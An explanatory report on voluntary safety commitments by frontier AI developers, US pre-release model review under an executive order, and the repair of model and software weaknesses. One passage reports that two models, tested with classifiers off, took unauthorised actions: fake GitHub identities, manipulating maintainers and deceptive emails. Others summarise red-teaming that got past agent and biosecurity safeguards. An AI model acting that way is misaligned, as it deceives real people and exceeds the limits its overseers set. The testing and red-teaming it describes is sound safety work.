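# Voluntary safeguard commitments by frontier AI developers and bilateral agreements to restrict access to powerful models

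## Background: the models, the parties and the meaning of "voluntary"

Voluntary safeguard commitments are promises by the companies that build the most capable AI models about how they will test, protect and release those models. No law requires these promises. Some are policies published by a single company, some are joint pledges, and some are signed agreements that let government officials examine a model before its release. The United States and China have also begun discussing how to keep these models away from criminals and terrorists.

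President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to share safety test results with the government, but his policy relied heavily on voluntary commitments, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) noted. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, the Trump administration became willing to work with developers on security after models appeared that could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a "protocol" to keep such models from people and groups outside any government.

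### Models, weights and withdrawal

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the group changes every few months. US policy also has a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for a model that the director of the National Security Agency has designated for its advanced cyber capabilities. The term comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order does not define the term, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials were to set the threshold through a classified benchmarking process. A model could therefore be at the frontier in biology and still fall outside the category because its cyber capabilities are modest.

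Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. A developer, the company that trains the model and decides how to release it, can keep the weights on servers it controls and let customers send requests over the internet. It can then refuse some requests, close accounts, change the protections quickly or switch the model off.

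Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government sent it an export-control order restricting foreign access to Fable and to the more capable Mythos, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from the public. According to Fortune (2026), the government in effect took both models off the market, then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security before they became available again.

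Four days after that withdrawal, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download the weights. US government testers assessed it, but neither they nor Z.ai could take back the downloaded copies. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, cite a 2024 Biden administration report for the point that users can modify a downloaded model without its developer's knowledge or control, which makes the original protections hard to maintain. They add that almost all of China's models are "open source", a term that commentators often use loosely for open-weight, and that the Trump administration encourages American open models too.

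While a model's weights are only on its developer's servers, a government can ask or order the developer to cut off a user's access. Once the weights are public, the government can only try to limit what people do with them. A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model also escapes the developer's control, so safeguards include security against theft as well as measures against misuse.

### Two meanings of "model vulnerability"

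Officials and journalists use "vulnerability" for two different problems. One is a flaw in a model's own protections, such as a way of wording a request that gets past a refusal. "Safeguard weakness" is a clearer name for this. The other is a software vulnerability, a flaw in a separate program, such as a browser or a hospital's record system, that a person or a model may find and exploit.

When software has a vulnerability, whoever maintains the program has to write a patch, and every user then has to install it. A weakness in a model's safeguards has to be fixed by the model's developer. If the model is hosted, the developer can apply the fix centrally. If it is open-weight, the developer can publish an improved version, but the old one stays in circulation.

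In Executive Order 14409, Trump told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with industry. The clause that sets it up limits its work to software vulnerabilities: coordinating the search for them, confirming them and getting patches distributed. It has no provision for safeguard weaknesses, though a reader could easily think it did from the Congressional Research Service's summary, which describes the clearinghouse as a place for information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats".

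Developers often give US evaluators versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by NIST, the US standards agency. Testing these versions is a sensible way to learn how dangerous the model's underlying abilities are, but it yields little evidence about how well the safeguards on the public version would hold. Evaluators would have to test those separately.

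In some models, a flaw in the safeguards can help people find flaws in other software. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with added safeguards that block sensitive cybersecurity and biology queries. Someone who bypassed them might get help finding software vulnerabilities, so a weakness in one company's model could lead to break-ins at organisations that had never used it.

### The parties

Most of the developers are American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each take part in at least one of the arrangements. Z.ai is one of several Chinese developers and, like most of them, publishes its model weights.

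Their main counterpart in Washington is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tests models by agreement with developers and belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it. Carvao (2025) read the new name as a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". The unit's own page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That fits an order of September 2026 in which Trump told all agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence" or "SI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies had still not done so in December. The agreements with developers predate this change and use the name CAISI.

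CAISI's place in the government is also unsettled. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department, decides which models count as covered frontier models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) drew attention to this choice because a civilian body such as NIST could have been given the task. CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations, but its agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The Treasury's role as lead agency for the clearinghouse drew criticism because neither AI nor cybersecurity is among its core competencies.

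The UK's AI Security Institute examines frontier models for the government and depends on developers to supply them. In China, the foreign ministry has spoken publicly for the government on the planned talks. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed in May that the two leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

The restrictions are meant to stop non-state actors, mainly criminals and terrorists. These actors have made no commitments, so only ordinary criminal law applies to them directly. In the June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, under existing laws against computer, wire and identity fraud.

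### A scale of obligation

These parties make commitments in six main forms, not all of them binding. The table lists the forms from the loosest to the most formal and shows who can object when a party breaks a promise.

| Form | Who can complain of a breach | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral company policy | Anyone, though the policy itself gives nobody a right to a remedy | The company's managers or board, or the press |
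| Public pledge | Fellow signatories, the government that arranged the pledge, the public | The company, in public; no body has power to rule on the complaint |
| Signed agreement with an agency | The agency or the developer | The other party, on whatever terms the agreement contains |
| Political understanding between states | Either government | The other government, through diplomatic channels |
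| Statute | The regulator or prosecutor whom the law empowers, and in some laws private parties | A court or an enforcement authority |
| Treaty | Another state that has joined it | The state in breach, or a body that the treaty sets up |

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos to the public was company policy. Nobody outside the company had a right to demand that decision or to hold Anthropic to it.

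Companies can also make voluntary commitments in public. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement that provides for "four layers of controls and auditing". Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. A signatory that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

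The signed agreements are more specific. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that covered evaluation before release and further study afterwards. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Under earlier agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic were to give NIST their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service found that these earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer. The lack of transparency matters for enforcement, because outsiders who cannot see what a developer agreed to do, or what the testers found, are unlikely to notice a breach.

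The nearest example between states is a 2024 declaration in which Biden and Xi both affirmed the need to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this was not a formal agreement. The two sides negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but neither made its restraint conditional on the other's. If one abandoned the policy, the other could protest but would lose nothing it had bargained for. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend the same approach for the AI talks and advise against seeking a binding treaty. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that go further and would probably place some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities.

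The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets binding rules for high-risk systems. In July 2026, the US Congressional Research Service still described a federal requirement to test models before release as something Congress could choose to impose. One bill in the House would require such tests for certain models. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, includes mandatory outside audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, according to the consultancy EY.

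The scale ranks types of commitment by how formally binding they are, which is a poor guide to how much they achieve. CAISI has examined unreleased models under agreements that no statute requires, while a treaty with vague terms and no inspections might achieve very little.

### What "voluntary" means in practice

In law, "voluntary" means that the developer may decline. Executive Order 14409 required federal agencies to design a framework for pre-release review within 60 days, but developers can stay out of it. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. Under section 5(c), the order gives nobody a right to enforce in court, so neither a citizen who thought a developer had cheated nor a developer who thought officials had mishandled its secrets could sue under it.

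The Congressional Research Service expects participants to benefit from closer collaboration on security with defence and civilian agencies. Participants can also help choose the trusted partners, the organisations that receive a covered model early. In return, participants may face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to break its safeguards.

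Participation may come close to "de facto mandatory", according to Mondaq, because a developer that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The action against Fable and Mythos gives that prediction some support. The government acted ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing power, using separate export-control powers that the order left unchanged. However, this is a single case and the controls concerned foreign access to the models, so it does not establish that the government would punish a company simply for declining a test.

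Developers sometimes decline to give governments access to their models. In September 2026, Kelly relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Pressure from the US government is presumably harder to resist than a request from Britain, because both companies are based in the United States and US officials have already restricted one product.

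The White House finalised the American framework in August 2026 but has not released the text, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Until the terms are public, only the government and the companies that have seen them can tell whether a developer has complied.

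## How governments examine a model before release

A government that wants to examine an unreleased model has to get it from the developer. In the United States, CAISI has signed testing agreements with individual companies since 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a second route, through which the NSA and other security agencies can examine models with strong cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute relies on whatever access companies grant it.

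### The testing agreements

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The institute, since renamed CAISI, had renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities by the time it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. NIST attributed the new terms to directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and to America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy, but did not say what had changed. Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), described the expansion as a sharp turn by a White House that had put fast innovation ahead of guardrails.

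Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, because its evaluators are looking for capabilities that affect national security. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. Some of the roughly 40 evaluations CAISI had finished by May covered advanced models that were still unreleased, so outsiders can't tell from public releases which models it has tested.

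The results go to officials and the developer. NIST expected the agreements to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides how to respond to an unwelcome finding. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the new executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The public can still read system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model, but the developer chooses what to include.

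### Britain's access

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They checked each model's abilities in biology, cyber operations and software development.

Britain still had access to at least some new American models in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, dated 3 September 2026, has sections on the British institute's evaluations of the model's alignment (how far it acts as its developer and users intend) and monitorability (how easily overseers can tell what it is doing). OpenAI published the card on the day it released Astra, so the institute must have worked on the model beforehand. According to reports that same month, OpenAI and Anthropic would withhold new models from Britain, narrowing access that had recently been quite deep.

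In July 2026 Britain's institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet and switched off key classifiers, the programs that screen a model's activity for cyber misuse. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, manipulated people who maintain software there and sent deceptive emails. The institute attributed the actions to a few connected behaviours, but its researchers still did not fully understand why the models had strayed from the test environment.

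Testers who remove a model's safeguards become responsible for containing it. The British institute built new network controls and real-time monitoring for this purpose. Any government body that asks for a model without safeguards needs similar precautions, and a developer has good reason to ask about them before handing it over.

### Section 3 of the executive order

CAISI's agreements cover national security in general, but the review process in Executive Order 14409 starts from cyber capabilities and gives the main roles to other agencies. In section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the process. NIST, CAISI's parent body, had only a consulting role.

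Their first task, under section 3(a), was to develop a classified set of tests to measure how capable a model is at cyber operations. The results determine the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of learning how close its model came to the threshold.

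Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The developer can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early, in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

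In the order, those 30 days run before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Press accounts often count them from public release instead. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes companies sharing previews before models reach the public, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, likewise counts the 30 days back from public release. The public may have to wait much longer, because the order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

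Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October and release it publicly on 1 November. Under the order's wording, government access could begin on 1 September, 30 days before the partners receive the model. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, access would begin on 2 October, a day after the partners received it. Officials would then be unable to examine the model before it left the company and would have little chance to help decide who should get it.

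The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials a single day would still comply with the order. Officials get access to the model and a say in choosing partners, but section 3 does not provide for them to issue a decision at the end. The order also does not set out what happens if they object to what they find.

Section 3(c), which disclaims mandatory licensing, ended talk in Washington of an "FDA for AI", modeled on the agency that approves new medicines. Just Security, a law and policy site, doubted that Trump had given up much, since he could not lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from an existing or new statute. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, focuses instead on the benchmark that agencies are now building to measure when a model has become dangerous. A mandatory system would need such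 a measure, so part of the technical work would already be done if Congress ever required pre-release review.

### The shelved May draft

The government nearly gave itself a longer window to review models before release. Schwartz and Palazzolo report in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that on 19 May 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Reflection AI and other companies on a planned order. Representatives of cloud providers, chip companies, cybersecurity firms and banks also attended. Two days later, Trump postponed the signing hours before the ceremony. According to CyberScoop, he told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried about competition with China.

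Politico obtained the seven-page draft and published it online the next day (PPC Land, 2026). The draft would have let developers give the government access for up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the June order as nearly identical, except that it cut the period to 30 days. Both texts ruled out mandatory licensing. Lennett attributes the postponement to an overnight campaign by prominent technology figures, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted".

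Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) noted that technology companies had broadly supported model testing, and the leading ones already sent models to CAISI, so hostility to testing does not explain the campaign very well. Three months would have been a long delay in a market where companies release new models every few weeks. A source also told Axios that sharing a model with Washington for up to 90 days might prevent a company from sharing it with friendly governments that wanted to run their own safety tests.

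### GPT-5.6, from first preview to release

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through government testing in June and July 2026, while officials were still writing the framework. Its passage is unusually well documented.

- Late May and early June: OpenAI began previewing the model for officials, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).
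- 12 June: The Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI was already in contact with the administration about its own release.
- 24 June: Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.
- 25 June: News emerged that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had made such a request before a model came out. A source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.
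- 26 June: OpenAI opened a limited preview to about 20 companies.
- Late June and early July: CAISI carried out more tests. OpenAI sent technical experts, who stayed in Washington to answer questions.
- 7 July: A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". OpenAI announced a launch date that night.
- 9 July: OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public.

The release to partners came about a month after the first previews, and the public launch followed 13 days later. This roughly matches the pattern in the executive order, although previewing a model's abilities for officials is not necessarily the same as giving them access to it. The full period from first previews to public launch was about six weeks, well over the 30 days that most readers of the press coverage would have expected.

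Accounts differ on who chose the first customers. Axios reported that the government had approved each of them, a stricter condition than OpenAI had anticipated. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. The order refers to collaboration in choosing partners, which could mean anything from sending officials a list to letting them veto names.

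OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest way to a broad launch but did not want them to become the "long-term default". It complained that they kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems against attack. Altman was more positive on the day of the public launch. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) quotes an interview in which he described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He approved of government testing if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next round to go more smoothly.

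Altman did not say what the "many changes" were. Officials may have found safeguard weaknesses that OpenAI then fixed, or the two sides may mostly have negotiated over customers and dates. Only the participants know which happened, so outsiders cannot use this case, the most closely reported so far, to judge whether pre-release review makes models safer.

### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the deadline. It would not tell Axios what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Semafor reported the next morning that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details, though officials were due to brief them a few hours later. The order had called for a framework designed "with AI developers", so it is odd that the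 largest developers knew so little about it.

Nvidia and Microsoft also attended the briefing on 4 August. Forlini's sources mentioned various smaller companies too, while a source told Nolan that only a handful of firms were present when officials discussed the framework itself. Nolan reports that those present agreed to the arrangement.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only from leaks. It reportedly applies to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. According to Nolan's source, officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The reported framework also seems to cover risks other than cyber capabilities and to exclude open-weight models, whereas Section 3 of the order concerns only cyber capabilities and makes no exception for open-weight models.

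That omission leaves the releases that are hardest to reverse unexamined, because a finding can keep an open-weight model out of circulation only before its release. As Nolan pointed out, it also excludes the models that worry Washington most, which are the open-weight releases from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American process would have had little influence over those companies anyway, but it could have covered American developers that publish their weights.

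Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This lets testers examine nearly the same product that customers will use, but a company with a finished model and a launch date has more to lose from a delay and less time to fix a deep flaw. A mixed group of administration officials runs the review, with no single agency in charge.

During the review, submitted models stay in high-security environments that log access in detail. According to an Axios report that Nolan quotes, companies heard that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan reads this as a limit on the developer's own staff. That would be a significant step, because AI companies use unreleased models internally, sometimes for months, and most oversight proposals have ignored this. An unreleased model was among those behind OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, a company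 that hosts AI models. But the phrase could also refer to government employees, since the order requires protection against insider risk while officials have the model. The two readings would produce very different rules, and nobody outside the process can check which is right.

Allied governments face similar uncertainty. Axios could not establish whether a foreign government might qualify as a trusted partner (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. In October, it was still unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). If it does, Britain's institute could lose early access to American models even when the developer is willing to provide it.

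### Which models have gone through it

No model is publicly known to have gone through the finished framework. GPT-5.6 came out almost a month before officials completed it. Google said on 21 July, also before the framework was complete, that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, is the obvious later candidate for a covered frontier model and would very likely meet any threshold. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

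The launch also resembled the sequence in the order. A limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme received Astra first, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But OpenAI had its own reasons for going slowly. It had delayed the release to add safety testing after realising that the model might reach the Critical level, at which its internal policy required extra safeguards. Neither Axios' report nor the safety overview in OpenAI's system card mentions a review by the US government. OpenAI may have submitted Astra without saying so, since the framework includes nondisclosure terms, or it may have relied on its own process.

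### The dispute over secrecy and choice

Smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved". Some would rather be inside the framework than exempt, even though exemption spares them a review. Companies that use open weights do not know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did. A company that missed the briefing has to decide whether to join without having read the terms. In September a coalition of groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the big companies that have read the framework.

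Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that campaigns for enforceable federal rules on AI, objects to keeping the framework from the public. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," it wrote on X. The group regards the framework as safety rules for companies that could endanger other people, who therefore need to be able to see whether the rules are any good. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act to have a civilian agency oversee frontier AI, similarly complained about burying oversight in the national security apparatus.

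Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, thinks the administration is exercising too much power. When Trump signed the order in June, Thierer called the idea that it was voluntary a "continuing fiction" and warned that such open-ended orders could let officials extend their control beyond security to other matters, including content. By August he was describing a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that looked likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

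Some on the left have reached the same conclusion. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that the export controls on Anthropic worked as a threat to every later developer. OpenAI limited its launch two weeks after that action. The think tank concedes that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos, but worries that secret criteria leave room for favouritism. Officials could, for example, name one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's.

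The White House denies that it licenses models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official who said, in response to Axios' report of a "green light" for GPT-5.6, that "no such permission is required or granted". The official added that companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release, and that any tests or meetings with government experts are voluntary.

That answer is legally correct, and OpenAI also described its limited launch as voluntary. But it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's reported wish to see the model "approved" across government, or with OpenAI's public statement that it would have preferred to run the launch differently. Thierer and the Center for American Progress have good evidence that officials shaped the release. They have less evidence that a refusal would have brought a penalty, because OpenAI agreed to what officials asked.

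The White House has not publicly defended the secrecy, and it declined to comment when Axios asked about its plans. There is a reasonable case for hiding the benchmarks. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to score just under the threshold, and a hostile government could learn what American officials consider dangerous. But the order requires secrecy only for the benchmarks. Officials could publish who is eligible, how long a review lasts, what protection a submitted model receives and whether allies can see it, without revealing the tests. They had not done so when CBS News asked in September, and Conner found the framework still unpublished on 13 October.

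## How weaknesses and incidents are reported and repaired

Pre-release review does little good unless someone fixes the weaknesses testers find. The developer fixes a model's safeguards, and the maintainer fixes other software, but a weakness in the mathematics of encryption requires work from everyone who uses that encryption.

### Weaknesses in a model's safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic published the clearest accounts of how such weaknesses are repaired on 12 September 2025, when both described their work with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

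OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer and websites on a customer's behalf. CAISI's team found two new security flaws in it. The team first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and posed as the customer on other websites. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

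The attack combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with a weakness in the model's safeguards. OpenAI was responsible for both the product and the model, which helps explain the speed of the repair.

The British institute's work with OpenAI took longer, running from May to August 2025. Its specialists tried to get past the safeguards that stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked again, with meetings about once a week. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Different reports led OpenAI to change the product, change how it enforced its policies, and retrain the classifiers that screen requests. OpenAI did not publish repair times for these fixes.

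By the end, the institute's testers could still find attacks that worked against the whole system, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. The institute concluded that OpenAI would probably detect and ban someone developing such an attack through its monitoring. This repair was more modest than patching a software bug, because it made the safeguards harder to defeat without guaranteeing that they would hold.

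Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers examined several versions of the classifiers that guard Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses directly. One attack worked so broadly that the company redesigned the safeguard instead of blocking only that attack. The testers had recently found another broad attack, and Anthropic was still using it to make improvements when it published. The account does not give the number of reports or any repair times.

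The testers reported to the developers under voluntary agreements, and the developers decided what to tell the public. NIST confirmed that CAISI's work had led to concrete security improvements, but both NIST and the UK AI Security Institute referred readers to the companies' posts for details. Outsiders therefore have good evidence that repairs happened but cannot find out which reports were still unresolved. Neither company described sharing the findings with its competitors, whose models may have had similar weaknesses.

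### Software vulnerabilities that a model finds

Security researchers usually handle flaws in other people's software through coordinated disclosure. They tell the maintainer privately, allow time for a patch, often 90 days, and publish the details once the patch is out or the deadline has passed. Secrecy keeps the flaw from attackers in the meantime, and the deadline discourages the maintainer from ignoring the report. Even after a patch is released, attackers can study it to find the flaw and target users who have not installed it.

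This custom developed when experts needed a long time to find a serious flaw. A model such as Claude Mythos can search a great deal of code quickly, but maintainers still have to confirm each report, write a fix that does not break something else and persuade users to install it. Many maintainers of widely used free software are volunteers. Anthropic gave some organisations a head start by sharing Mythos with them through Project Glasswing, but faster searches help defenders only if repairs keep up. Defenders may have little time to manage this. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an open letter whose signatories expected more frequent and more complicated AI cyberattacks within months.

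The US government is trying to manage the flow of reported flaws through an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury 30 days from 2 June 2026 to form it with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its members are supposed to avoid unknowingly duplicating each other's scans, confirm flaws, decide which repairs are most urgent, and distribute patches.

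Checking and ranking reports would help a maintainer who has hundreds of them and doesn't know which to fix first. But the order doesn't require companies to submit the flaws they find, and it sets no deadline for maintainers to fix them. Soon after Trump signed the order, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy listed basic questions that agencies still had to answer, including who would govern the clearinghouse, which companies would join and what responsibilities members would have. It also asked how the wider voluntary framework would handle confidentiality and legal liability. A company might hesitate to hand over an unpatched flaw without knowing who else would see it.

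The choice of agencies is also awkward. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a similar centre for sharing information about AI threats, led by the Department of Homeland Security with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In the June order, Trump put the Treasury in charge and gave CAISI no named role. The Treasury must consult the NSA, which collects intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws. Section 2(d) does not bar the NSA from using a flaw it learns about through the clearinghouse before the maintainer has patched it.

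Patches also have to reach organisations with few technical staff. Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy took this as a sign that officials expect AI-assisted attacks to hit these organisations hardest.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

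Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve in practice. If somebody finds a much easier way to solve one, every program that relies on it becomes less secure, even a carefully written one. Repairing the weakness means moving to a method based on different mathematics, which sometimes requires new hardware. The move doesn't protect data that an attacker has already copied and stored in the hope of reading it later.

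Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), released on 28 July, described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published further results on lattice cryptography, which underlies several of the new "post-quantum" standards designed to withstand quantum computers. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the company first showed these results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers.

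Other findings stayed secret because they affected encryption in use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

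On 2 December the NSA told the owners of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. In a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA disclosed that American companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies endorsed the advice the same day.

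Officials did not identify the affected methods. In its guidance, the NSA listed several for its operators to remove, some of them common on ordinary websites, but did not say that anyone had weakened them. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed his firm had received a briefing. He advised people to assume the problem affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most web traffic, according to posts collected by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

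Rumours spread in the absence of information. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thought that much of the early talk came from a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were holding back major discoveries. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) warned in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that organisations that panic may rush their upgrades and disable important systems.

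### The reported request to pause

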